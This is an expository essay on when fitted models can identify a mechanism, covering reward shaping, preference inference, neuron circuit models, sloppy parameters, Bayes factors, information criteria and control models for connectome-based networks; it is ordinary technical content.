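$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, except for the first. The learner cannot choose where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount and the best one stays best.

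Suppose a mouse can reach 10 units of food through room A or 8 units through room B. Each route takes two steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so route A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and route B is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Now suppose room B has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has a potential of zero. Entering B then earns a bonus of 4.5, but leaving it carries a penalty of 5, which reduces the reward for reaching the food from 8 to 3. Route B is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.2. A mouse that likes entering room B and dislikes leaving it would therefore make the same choice as a mouse that cares only about food.

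Observing how a system learns may not reveal its mechanism. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with suitably different estimates of the value of its actions. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of rules for choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable.

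The two mice would choose differently if they cared less about the future. If $\gamma$ fell to 0.5 and the rewards stayed the same, the mouse that cares only about food would still take route A, which is worth 5 to it, against 4 for route B. The mouse that loves room B would switch to route B, which would now be worth 4.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6 to it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out every change of reward that leaves a given task's best policies unchanged. It also cites studies in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity about the reward.

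All of this assumes that the agent makes the best possible choices, which people don't always do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption and found a much worse problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

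For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. A chess player who usually wins might want to win and plan well, want nothing and follow a fixed list of moves, or want to lose and plan exactly backwards, choosing the best move for winning every time by mistake. If $p$ is the planner that plans well, the backwards planner $-p$ is defined by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so giving $-p$ the reversed reward $-R$ produces the same behaviour as giving $p$ the reward $R$. Paying the player to lose a game would not expose the backwards planning, because a player who hated money and planned backwards would respond to the offer like anyone else.

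Scientists usually dismiss such stories because they are contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann found that a preference for simplicity does not rule them out, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for "wants to lose, plans backwards" is only slightly longer than one for "wants to win, plans well", because it adds just two minus signs. The fixed list of moves is even simpler by this measure. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the list contains little else, so it is always close to the shortest explanation possible.

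They also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is much longer, because it has to specify all of a person's biases and how strong each one is. They support this with examples but offer it only as a conjecture, and the evidence doesn't justify a stronger claim. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and one could design a language to favour any answer. The result about reversed goals is stronger because it needs only a language in which a minus sign adds little length.

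Preferring simpler explanations can still rule out pointless additions, such as a planner that works differently only on days nobody has observed. But on this account, we can infer a person's goals only with the help of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. We make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers only behaviour, so looking inside the chess player's head might well rule out the fixed list. It is less clear that this would rule out the reversed goals, since the same brain signal could stand for growing hope of a win or shrinking hope of a loss.

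### The lobster's stomach

The competing mechanisms so far are mathematical constructions. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) looked for similar ones in a realistic model of neurons. They modelled the circuit behind the *pyloric rhythm*, a repeating pattern of three bursts of activity in a small cluster of neurons that controls a lobster's stomach. Biologists already knew which neurons in this circuit connect to which.

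The researchers simplified the circuit to three model neurons and seven inhibitory synapses. They chose five versions of the pacemaker neuron, five of a neuron called LP and six of one called PY, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving neuron's activity. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

About a fifth of the model circuits produced three bursts in the right order. To find out how many resembled a lobster's, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They kept only the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average on all 15 features, which left 452,516, or 2.2 per cent of all those tested. These included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses still ranged over every strength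 tested. Even among circuits within 10 per cent of a single chosen rhythm on every feature, most synapses varied over the whole range.

The rhythm ruled out nearly 98 per cent of the circuits. Its speed depended largely on the pacemaker. The connection from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1 per cent of the remaining circuits, and the same connection is weak in the animal. So a modeller who fitted this circuit to recordings of the rhythm could have some confidence that the LP-to-PY synapse is weak, but almost none in the estimated strengths of the other six synapses.

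Prinz and colleagues suggested that real lobsters might also differ widely from one another in these properties. This goes beyond what the models show, because evolution and development may use only a small part of the range that would work. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is suited to answering such a question. Even if every lobster had identical synapses, fitting a model to their rhythm alone would not reveal how strong those synapses were.

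Prinz and colleagues thought that further conditions might narrow the range of possible circuits. One such condition is that a model circuit should keep working when chemicals called neuromodulators alter the properties of its neurons and synapses. This test is sensible because circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may respond differently to a drug. In simulations of this test, however, the circuits that passed still differed widely in some of their parameters.

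### Parameters that hardly matter

In models of the chemistry inside cells, the data only partly constrain many parameters. The sum of two decaying signals, $e^{-k_1t} + e^{-k_2t}$, shows why. With decay rates of 1 and 1.2, the sum at time 1 is 0.669. Raising both rates by 0.1 lowers it to 0.605. But if the lower rate rises by 0.1 and the higher one falls by 0.1, so that both are 1.1, the sum is almost unchanged at 0.666. Such data determine the average of the two rates about nineteen times more precisely than the difference between them.

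Researchers call a model *sloppy* if its parameters show this pattern on a large scale. Near the best fit, the error grows roughly as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_1 d_1^2 + \lambda_2 d_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_n d_n^2\right)$$

where each $d$ is a step along some combination of parameters and each $\lambda$ measures how much the fit suffers for it. In a sloppy model the $\lambda$s are spread over many powers of ten. If one is a million times smaller than another, a modeller can move a thousand times further in its direction for the same loss of fit.

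After finding this pattern in one model, Gutenkunst and colleagues looked for it in sixteen others from the literature and found that all of them were sloppy (*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, 2007). Enough measurements would eventually fix each combination of parameters, but in practice the problem can be as bad as non-identifiability. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so fixing the worst combination as precisely as the best could take a million times as many measurements.

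A model can predict accurately without precise values for its individual parameters, as long as the prediction depends mainly on combinations of parameters that the data determine well. Gutenkunst and colleagues argue that focusing on parameter values "may be a very inefficient route to useful models". Even measuring all but one of the parameters directly might leave the predictions poor, if the missing one belongs to a combination that strongly affects them.

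I would accept this reply for a forecast and refuse it for a claim about mechanism.

The sum of the two signals is almost the same whether the rates are 1 and 1.2 or both 1.1. But if an experimenter blocks the second signal, the first is 0.368 with the unequal rates and 0.333 with the equal ones. A prediction about removing a part can depend on the very parameter combinations that the original data constrained poorly.

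### Pictures or descriptions in the mind

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they argued over whether people imagine a scene using something like a picture, with points laid out in space, or an abstract description made of *propositions*, such as "the knight attacks the king". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that people's behaviour could not show which they use.

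A theory of representation makes no predictions, he pointed out, until somebody adds the processes that use it. He divided these into three: encoding $E$ turns a stimulus into an internal representation, transformation $T$ turns one representation into another, and decoding $D$ turns the result into a response. Suppose a function $f$ translates every picture into a description, without losing any distinction, and can be reversed. Then a theory with descriptions can use the processes

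$$E^* = fE, \qquad T^* = fTf^{-1}, \qquad D^* = Df^{-1}$$

and give the same response to every stimulus, since $D^*T^*E^* = DTE$. This is the rule for relabelling hidden units again, with pictures and descriptions in place of lists of activities.

Anderson compared two explanations of an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and turns it upright in small steps. On his rival theory, the mind holds a list of lines, lengths and angles, and changes one number, the letter's angle, in equally small steps. If each step takes the same time, both theories predict the same answers and reaction times. Anderson thought that changing the number slowly, even though the mind could change it at once, was no more arbitrary than turning a picture slowly.

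Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, restated an objection he had first made in 1979. Two theories are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent only if they also go through the same steps. Psychologists have evidence about those steps. One theory might get its predicted reaction times from an equation added for that purpose, while another gets them from the number of operations performed. He argued that nobody would treat these theories as equally good, even if the predicted times were identical.

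The dispute depends on whether the time each step takes can be chosen freely. Anderson's proof works for reaction times because the step times in the rival theory can be set to whatever values are needed. If other experiments have already fixed those times, they can't be adjusted to fit, and reaction times become evidence about the steps. Without such limits, Pylyshyn's preference for the second theory is a judgement of quality, which Anderson could have accepted without giving up his theorem.

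Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He listed several fallacies, including the assumption that a reversible function connects the states of rival theories. This criticism is fair. If a mental picture records exact distances and a description records only "left of", no function can recover the picture from the description, and a test of memory for distance could distinguish the two theories. Anderson had stated this assumption explicitly, but he could satisfy it only by allowing descriptions as detailed as the pictures.

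Hayes-Roth also held that a difference in representation can change performance qualitatively. For example, Roman and Arabic numerals carry the same information, so the psychologist Herbert Simon would have called them informationally equivalent, but long multiplication is far easier with Arabic numerals. If a system had limited time, the problems it had difficulty with would show which numerals it used.

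Anderson also considered criteria other than behaviour. He thought parsimony favoured a single code for all information, while efficiency favoured three, one each for spatial, verbal and abstract information. He concluded that only decisive physiological data could settle the matter, and he doubted that they would come soon. He still thought theories could be tested, because an experiment that refutes a model also refutes every model equivalent to it.

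### Which data break a tie

Further data can distinguish between two mechanisms only if the mechanisms predict different results for the new measurements. Much of the data that modellers collect does not meet this condition.

| Further data | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| More trials of the same kind | The fair coin and the biased one; sloppy parameters, at great cost | The two-unit systems |
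| New inputs or tasks | Machines that respond differently to some input | Machines equivalent in Moore's sense; reversed goals with a reversed planner |
| Reaction times | Processes whose steps have known durations | Processes whose steps may take any time the modeller likes |
| Recordings from inside | Systems that differ in the activity of a known part | Systems recorded only through an unknown mixture of parts |
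| Changes to a part | Systems in which that part does different work | Systems in which the change affects an unknown mixture of parts |

In the two-unit example, recording from inside the system distinguishes the two mechanisms if the electrode is on a known unit. After the pulse, an electrode on the second unit reads 1, 0.5, 0.25 in System 1 and 0, 1, 1.4 in System 2. But many instruments record a blend of many neurons in unknown proportions, and such a recording is another output of the system. If the proportions in System 1 are $M$, System 2 produces exactly the same recording with proportions $MT^{-1}$, so without knowing the proportions we can't tell which system produced it.

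The same is true of stimulation that reaches an unknown mixture of neurons, because it is just another input. Holding the second unit at zero distinguished the systems because the experimenter knew which unit it was. Even good recordings from single neurons usually leave most of the others unobserved. Researchers can use artificial networks whose wiring they know to check whether a network fitted to such partial recordings recovers the right connections.

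## Measuring what else the model could have fitted

How strongly a fit supports a proposed mechanism depends on which other results the same model would have fitted just as well. A reader can't judge this just from knowing that rival mechanisms exist.

In psychology, theories with free parameters often gain credence because they fit data closely. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, called this a mistake. A reader, they argued, needs three more pieces of information:

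- How much the theory could not have fitted.
- How firmly the data rule out those outcomes. If a theory predicts that people will recall 40 to 49 per cent of a list, a measurement of 44 per cent, give or take 30, hardly tests it.
- How likely the other outcomes were. A theory on which people forget more as time passes rules out every rising curve, but nobody expected one.

They also knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

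Rodgers and Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin, but not end, with good empirical fits. Roberts and Pashler answered that a fit supports a theory only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. The two positions are partly compatible. It makes sense to check the fit early because a bad fit can eliminate a model, but passing the check is not evidence for a model that could not have failed it. Navarro, in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, discusses an example that suits both positions, the Rescorla-Wagner model of how animals learn that one event signals another. The model accounted well for many known results, but Navarro was more impressed that it predicted new ones.

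Choosing the model that fits best can also favour a wrong one. A simulation in *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2016) drew samples from an exponential distribution, which peaks at its lower end and has a long tail. A bell-shaped normal distribution fitted 98 per cent of these samples better than an exponential did. The normal distribution has an extra parameter, which can help it fit the chance variation in each sample.

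### Ten to one between two perfect fits

Suppose an experiment can produce any whole-number score from 0 to 99. Theory A allows only scores from 40 to 49, and theory B allows all 100. Each theory has one free parameter, the score it predicts, and assigns equal probability to every score it allows. The experiment produces 44. Both theories fit perfectly when their parameter is set to 44.

Before the experiment, however, the probability of a score of 44 was 1 in 10 under A and 1 in 100 under B, so the result favours A by 10 to 1. A score of 63 would have refuted A, but B would have fitted it just as perfectly as 44.

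Statisticians call these two probabilities *marginal likelihoods*. If $D$ is the data, $M$ the model and $\theta$ its parameters, the marginal likelihood is

$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta, M)\,p(\theta \mid M)\,d\theta$$

The first term under the integral is the probability of the data for one setting of the parameters. The second is the *prior*, which is how plausible that setting was before anyone saw the data. The integral averages this probability over all the settings, weighted by the prior. A best fit uses only the highest probability, which is 1 for both theories. B has a lower average because 99 of its 100 settings predict the wrong score.

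The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*. Readers multiply their prior odds by it to get their new odds, so their conclusions still depend on what they believed before. If the Bayes factor is 10 in favour of A, someone who thought A and B equally likely should give A a probability of about 91 per cent. Someone who gave A only one chance in a hundred should raise that to about 9 per cent.

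Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, used Bayes factors to quantify Roberts and Pashler's argument. In their hypothetical trial, patients receive one of two treatments. A vague hypothesis predicts a success rate anywhere below 50 per cent for the first treatment and anywhere above 50 per cent for the second. A specific hypothesis predicts rates of 20 to 30 per cent and 70 to 80 per cent respectively. In the data, exactly a quarter of patients recover on the first treatment and three quarters on the second, so both hypotheses fit. They compare each hypothesis with a catch-all on which every pair of success rates is equally likely.

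| Bayes factor against the catch-all | 4 patients per treatment | 20 patients per treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Vague hypothesis | 2.64 | 3.89 |
| Specific hypothesis | 4.37 | 16.53 |

Data from 8 patients support the specific hypothesis more strongly than data from 40 support the vague one. The vague hypothesis is also close to its maximum Bayes factor of 4 to 1 over the catch-all, because it covers a quarter of the catch-all's possibilities. The specific hypothesis covers a hundredth of them, so its Bayes factor could reach 100 to 1, but it would also collapse much sooner if the success rates fell outside its range.

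Van Dongen and colleagues argue that researchers can only test a theory against a competitor, and complain that Roberts and Pashler left this out. The complaint is fair, because A's advantage of 10 to 1 is only over B. A theory that allowed only the scores 43, 44 and 45 would have beaten A by more than 3 to 1.

Even a huge Bayes factor may not identify a single mechanism. The two-unit systems described earlier give the same output for every input, so if their priors match, their marginal likelihoods are equal for any data.

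### What the prior does to the answer

A defender of B could object that the scores are not all equally likely under B. If half of B's probability is spread evenly over 40 to 49 and the other half over the remaining 90 scores, 44 has a probability of 1 in 20, and A's advantage drops to 2 to 1. If the scale instead ran to 999 and B's probability were spread evenly over all of it, A's advantage would be 100 to 1, although the data and the best fits are the same in all three cases.

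Some statisticians see this as a reason to take priors seriously. Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* argues that a model makes predictions only together with its prior, so the data test both. On this view, a theorist who leaves the prior vague has not finished stating the theory. That is reasonable when a parameter represents something, such as how fast a memory fades, because earlier experiments may suggest a range for it.

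Researchers often use their software's default prior instead, which can mislead them. In *Null hypothesis testing, estimation, and prediction*, Tendeiro, Kiers and Monden (2025) studied the usual default for comparing two groups. They found that the Bayes factor may favour the model with a difference between the groups, even though that model can generate much more unreasonable data than the model with no difference.

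The problem is worse for a neural network, because nobody knows in advance what value any given weight is likely to take, and averaging over every setting of half a million weights is infeasible. Approximations exist, but their results still depend on a prior that no biological knowledge supports.

### Why counting parameters fails

Many researchers avoid priors by charging each model a fee for its parameters. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) gives the standard advice for comparing models of brain activity, which is to penalise parameters with the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion, or else to test the fitted model on independent data. If $k$ is the number of free parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $\hat L$ the probability of the data at the best fit, the criteria are

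$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln\hat L, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln\hat L$$

and the lower score wins. To pay for itself under AIC, an extra parameter must make the data about 2.7 times as probable. Under BIC it must make them $\sqrt n$ times as probable, which is ten times for a hundred observations. AIC estimates how well the model will predict new data of the same kind. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood when data are plentiful and determine every parameter.

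Both criteria rely on the parameter count, which is a poor guide to flexibility, as the one-parameter sine curve showed. Van Dongen and colleagues borrow another example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts rain in Turin on three days of next month, while another predicts it on the third, fourth and seventh. Neither has a free parameter, but in a month of 30 days the first allows 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days and the second allows one.

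In 2018 Steven Piantadosi found a simple one-parameter function that can fit any scatter plot as closely as desired. Marginal Revolution's *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018) traces the result to chaos theory. A decimal version of the trick stores the values 0.37, 0.82 and 0.15 as the single number 0.378215 by writing their digits one after another. This number is within 0.01 of the first value. Multiplying it by 100 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.8215, which is within 0.01 of the second. Repeating the step leaves 0.15, the third value.

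*Real numbers, data science and chaos* does the same with binary digits, where doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and then turns the procedure into a smooth formula:

$$f_\alpha(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{x\tau}\arcsin\sqrt{\alpha}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the position of a data point in the list, $\tau$ is the number of binary digits of accuracy and $\alpha$ is the only free parameter. Fitting a thousand points to eight binary digits each requires an $\alpha$ with about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula cannot predict the next point, because $\alpha$ encodes only the listed points and not any pattern in them.

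AIC and BIC would penalise this formula for only one parameter, so it could score better than a genuine model with three. Its marginal likelihood would be tiny, because that measure averages the likelihood over all values of $\alpha$. With a uniform prior on $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, only about one value in $10^{2400}$ would reproduce the thousand points.

Counting parameters can also make a model look worse than it is. John D. Cook's *From logistic regression to AI* describes how a statistician with 200 patients might fit four parameters and worry about each one. Engineers now fit billions, and the resulting models often work. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and his colleagues trained image-recognition networks that had more parameters than training pictures. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, the networks learned them perfectly. The same networks recognised new pictures well when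 trained on the correct labels. So a network flexible enough to memorise noise can still generalise when the data contain a real pattern.

Part of the explanation may be that what a model can produce differs from what it usually produces. In *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) chose parameters and starting values at random for several simple equations and recorded the resulting patterns. For the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, simple patterns were much more probable than complex ones. The Bernoulli map, which is the doubling rule that stores a data set in one number, showed no such bias. Training does not choose a network's weights at random, so this is at best an analogy, but it shows why a list of everything a model could fit should also include how often each outcome occurs. The marginal likelihood takes account of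 these frequencies because it is an average that depends on them.

AIC and BIC are reasonable for comparing small models when there are enough data to determine each parameter. In a large network or a sloppy model, changing many combinations of parameters hardly affects the output. The number of parameters is then a poor measure of flexibility, and an AIC or BIC score calculated from it has no clear meaning.

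More sophisticated penalties can also go wrong. The *minimum description length* criterion selects the model that allows the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. Navarro used a version of it to compare two equations for forgetting, $y = ae^{-bt}$ and $y = ae^{-bt^w}$. The first equation is the second with $w = 1$, so it can't be more flexible, but the criterion assigned it a higher complexity.

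### Looking at what the model can do

A modeller can also measure flexibility directly, by running the model. The simplest method is to simulate the experiment before fitting anything:

1. Write down a plausible range for each parameter, using only what was known before the experiment.
2. Draw a few thousand sets of parameters from those ranges and simulate the experiment with each, using the real number of trials and the real amount of noise.
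3. Plot the results on the measure that the paper's claim is about, such as the difference between two conditions.
4. Mark on the same plot the outcomes that seemed plausible beforehand, judging by earlier experiments and rival theories.
5. Estimate how many of the plausible outcomes the model rarely or never produced, and only then compare it with the data.

The fourth step comes from *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020), which argues that a measure of complexity shows only that a bad fit was possible, while a strong test requires that one was plausible. Suppose people must choose between two answers, and a theory predicts that they will be right more than half the time. The theory excludes half of all possible scores, but people who guess at random already score about 50 per cent, so hardly anyone expected a score in the excluded half.

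Van Dongen and colleagues accept the general idea but point out that Vanpaemel does not specify how many plausible outcomes a theory must exclude. He also lets the cut-off for "rarely" vary with context, and uses 99.99 per cent in his example. A modeller therefore has to choose both numbers, preferably before seeing the data.

Simulation also exposes bad priors. *Comment on Modelling in Cognitive Science* illustrates this with a task in which people earn money by pumping up a balloon that may burst. If the simulated players pumped thousands of times on every balloon, the modeller would know before collecting any data that something was wrong with the assumed parameter ranges.

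This method takes little compute for a model with five parameters. A large network with random weights also takes little compute to run, but it mostly produces meaningless output. The modeller wants to know what the network could do after training, so each simulated outcome would require a full training run.

A second method, described in *Global model analysis by parameter space partitioning* (Pitt, Kim and colleagues, 2006), divides a model's possible parameter values into regions, one for each qualitative pattern the model can produce. If an experiment has three conditions, for example, the model's scores can fall in six orders, ignoring ties. A computer searches for parameter settings that produce each order and estimates how much of the parameter space each order occupies. If all six occupy similar amounts, matching the observed order is weak evidence for the model. If the observed order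 fills 95 per cent of the space, the model could hardly have predicted anything else.

CRAN's free *Package 'psp'* does this search and returns a table of the patterns it found and the number of parameter sets that produced each. The sizes of the regions need careful interpretation because they depend on the scale of the parameters. For example, if a parameter runs from 0.01 to 100, the regions take up different shares of that range when the modeller works with its logarithm. Choosing a scale therefore amounts to choosing a prior.

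Trying every combination of ten values per parameter takes a thousand runs for three parameters and ten billion for ten. A guided search needs far fewer runs, but it will not cover half a million weights. The builder of a large network could instead vary a few design choices, such as the number of units or the size of the training steps, with a training run for each combination. This would show how much the result depends on the design, but not what the weights could have fitted.

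The third method is the most useful for networks, and it consists of fitting the model to data that the target system did not produce:

1. Make a false data set by shuffling the real one or inventing another.
2. Fit the model to it with the same procedure, the same amount of training and the same number of attempts.
3. Repeat this with several false data sets and compare those fits with the fit to the real data.

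If the model fits false data equally well, its fit to the real data is no evidence for the theory. The choice of false data matters, though. Shuffling the video frames of a walking fly would produce movements that no body with mass could make, and a failure to imitate them would be due more to physics than to the model. A better test would use gaits that the body can manage but flies don't use, such as stepping the legs in a different order. To test a model of human choices, one could keep the options in each trial and shuffle the responses. If the model still fits, it has not captured how the options affect the choice.

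Training the model on twenty false data sets takes twenty times as much computation as the original training. Using fewer is still informative, because if the model reproduced even one invented gait, that would prove it could have fitted something flies don't do.

*Global Model Analysis by Landscaping*, by Navarro, Myung and colleagues, extends the comparison to two models. It sketches how well each model performs relative to the other across the full range of their parameter values. If one model can nearly always imitate the other, a researcher may learn before running the experiment that the planned data cannot distinguish them.

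### How demanding the behaviour is

These methods all examine the model, but a good fit may also be unimpressive because the behaviour was easy to match, as with the imitated fly walk.

A camera that records a walking animal for ten seconds at 300 frames a second gives 3,000 values for each joint angle. But if the movement repeats exactly, and each cycle is smooth enough to need only three pairs of sine and cosine waves, seven numbers and the length of the cycle describe the whole record for that joint. Recording for an hour would give more than a million values per joint, but the extra values wouldn't constrain a model any further.

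Steady walking may also leave parts of a mechanism unused. Suppose a controller corrects any departure $d$ from the normal leg angle at a rate $k$, so that after a push the error shrinks as

$$d(t) = d_0e^{-kt}$$

Without a push, $d_0$ is zero and every value of $k$ produces the same perfect walk. After a push of 10 degrees, a controller with $k = 1$ per second is still about 6 degrees out half a second later, while one with $k = 5$ is out by less than 1. (Real walking wobbles a little by itself, so a careful analysis of an undisturbed recording could give some information about $k$.)

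Matching the responses to many different disturbances is much harder than matching one. If a wrong mechanism had one chance in five of matching each response, it would match ten independent ones about once in ten million attempts. This calculation holds only if the model uses the same parameter values throughout and no single reflex handles all ten disturbances. A large network trained on all ten might learn ten separate responses. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on both the difficulty of the task and the flexibility of the model, and a good way to assess them together is to test whether the model can also fit false responses to the same ten disturbances.

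A sensible task can still produce data that are easy for a model to fit, as a dispute about visual memory shows. In a common experiment, people see some coloured squares and, after a pause, say whether one of them has changed colour. One theory holds that each item is either stored or lost, and another that memories vary continuously in strength. The experimenter varies how often a colour changes, which makes people more or less willing to report a change, and plots correct reports of a change against false alarms. The all-or-none theory predicts a straight line, and the continuous theory predicts a curve.

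The two predictions overlap in one region of the plot, so this test is less clear than it looks. In *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the main studies supporting the all-or-none theory and found that the data from several experiments could not distinguish it from the continuous theory. When they used conditions that could distinguish the two, the continuous theory did better. Researchers had relied on the original result for more than a decade, and many still use a measure of memory capacity based on it.

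### When the statistics answer a different question

Navarro raises a more basic objection. Model selection methods are usually meant to find the model that best predicts data from the same process as the existing data, but scientists often want to know which ideas will still work in a different experiment. All models in psychology are wrong somewhere, and a detail that nobody cares about may decide the statistical comparison between them.

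Navarro's deliberately silly example compares a law that an event always happens with a model that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose the event happens 999,999 times in a million. Under the law, a failure has probability zero, so the law's marginal likelihood is zero and the Bayes factor rejects it with certainty. Any sensible scientist would still keep the law and allow for the occasional error. Adding a small error rate would repair the example, but in real research it is often unclear which auxiliary assumption needs repair.

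The other example comes from Navarro's own work with the psychologist Michael Lee. People judged the similarity of nine items, made from three shapes in three colours. Statistical selection placed the items in a four-dimensional space, the simplest that adequately described the judgements. Models that used this space failed badly to account for how people sorted the same items into categories. People were attending to single features, such as whether an item was a circle, which four dimensions could not represent separately but six could. Statistical selection had correctly identified the simplest description of the similarity judgements, but the researchers wanted a description of how people represent the items.

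In a later study of how people generalise from examples, Navarro and colleagues tested a model whose outputs correlated with people's answers at 0.91 to 0.95 in three experiments. They largely ignored these correlations and instead listed the main qualitative effects, such as a change in the order of two conditions when people saw more examples. They then ran the model across its parameter values and found that it produced these effects under most of the values.

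Navarro's objection therefore applies to letting a single score decide between models, and does not weaken the case for measuring flexibility. The check on the qualitative effects, loosely based on parameter space partitioning, shows what else the theory could have fitted, which is what Roberts and Pashler asked. It also has a practical advantage over a Bayes factor, because a reader who doubts the chosen effects can replace them and rerun the model.

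## Control models that replace the part said to matter

Fitting a model to false data shows what the whole model could have matched. But modellers usually credit a success to one part, such as the wiring diagram. To test that, they can take the part out and see whether the model still succeeds. A *control model* is a copy in which the part said to matter has gone, or in which something shuffled or artificial stands in its place. (The digital sphinx had no such control for its worm wiring.)

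1. Name the part and what it is supposed to achieve. "The wiring makes turns more accurate" and "the wiring speeds up learning" need different measurements.
2. Build copies that differ only in that part. If the replacement involves chance, build several, because one shuffled graph may be unusually good or bad.
3. Train every copy with the same data, number of steps and number of attempts. Put as much work into choosing the controls' settings as the original's, and don't start one copy from values trained in another.
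4. Compare the copies on the measure named at the start, and check that the gap exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

If a control performs as well as the original model, the replaced part was not necessary for that performance. If the original performs better, the difference comes from something the control changed, but a crude control changes many things at once.

### From a generic network to a rewired one

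The loosest of three common controls for a wiring diagram is a generic network, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. A random graph is stricter because it has the same number of neurons and connections as the connectome, but its connections are placed at random. Most neurons in such a graph have a similar number of partners, whereas a few neurons in a real brain have a great many.

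A *degree-preserving* rewired graph keeps those busy neurons. The modeller starts from the real connectome, picks two connections at random and swaps their targets, so that A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. After enough swaps, the connections are random except that every neuron keeps its original number of inputs and outputs.

| Control | What it keeps | Why the connectome might still beat it |
|---|---|---|
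| Generic network | The task and the training | Almost any difference in design |
| Random graph | Number of neurons and connections | Some neurons have far more partners than others |
| Rewired graph | Each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | Who connects to whom, or anything else the swaps disturbed |

### Reservoir computing

A random network can be surprisingly hard to beat. Reservoir computing, to which the makers of the sphinx compared their model, often uses one as its fixed recurrent network. A typical version, with the trained *readout* that turns the network's activity into an output, is

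$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)x_t + \alpha\tanh(Wx_t + W_{\mathrm{in}}u_t + b), \qquad y_t = W_{\mathrm{out}}x_t$$

where $u$ is the input, $x$ the units' activity, $y$ the output and $\alpha$ the speed at which the units respond. Training finds only $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, which takes a single regression.

An example with two units shows why this works. Suppose the task requires a response that starts at zero after a pulse, rises and then fades. In System 1, described earlier, both units decay from 1, the first more slowly than the second. A readout with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts the second from the first, which gives 0, 0.4, 0.56, 0.604, 0.594 and then a slow decline. This is the required response, though neither unit was designed to produce it. A few hundred random units give the readout many more responses to combine, but the modeller has to scale $W$ so that activity neither dies out at once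 nor grows out of control.

Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, used real brain wiring as the reservoir. They took maps of the connections between 83 brain regions in 200 adults and tested them on a standard problem, imitating a nonlinear system with a memory of about ten steps. On average, the real maps performed better than rewired copies of themselves by 0.98 standard deviations of the copies' scores. But the rewiring had also moved the strong and weak connections around. When the researchers shuffled the strengths on the intact wiring, 28 per cent of the advantage turned out to come from the placement of the strengths, which left 0.70 standard deviations for the wiring itself. With two other common ways of reassigning strengths after rewiring, the share that came from their placement rose to 56 and 75 per cent.

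In 524 newborns, the advantage of the wiring was larger, at 2.28 standard deviations. But when Bertamini and colleagues matched an artificial "small-world" graph, with mostly local connections and a few random long ones, to the newborn connectome's size and connection strengths, it performed as well or better. So a brain's wiring can outperform a rewired version without that advantage being specific to brains.

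### A connectome that steers better than its controls

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used all three controls in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. Their Fly-connectomic Graph Model drives the same simulated fly body as the sphinx, but with the connectome of a fly's brain. Each neuron holds 32 numbers instead of a single activity level. A trained encoder feeds the sensor readings to the sensory neurons. Signals pass along the connections in four rounds, multiplied each time by the signed synapse count. A small trained network, shared by all neurons, updates their states. Each neuron also has a trainable "descriptor", a set of numbers that lets it respond in its own way. A trained decoder turns the output neurons' states into 59 commands to the body.

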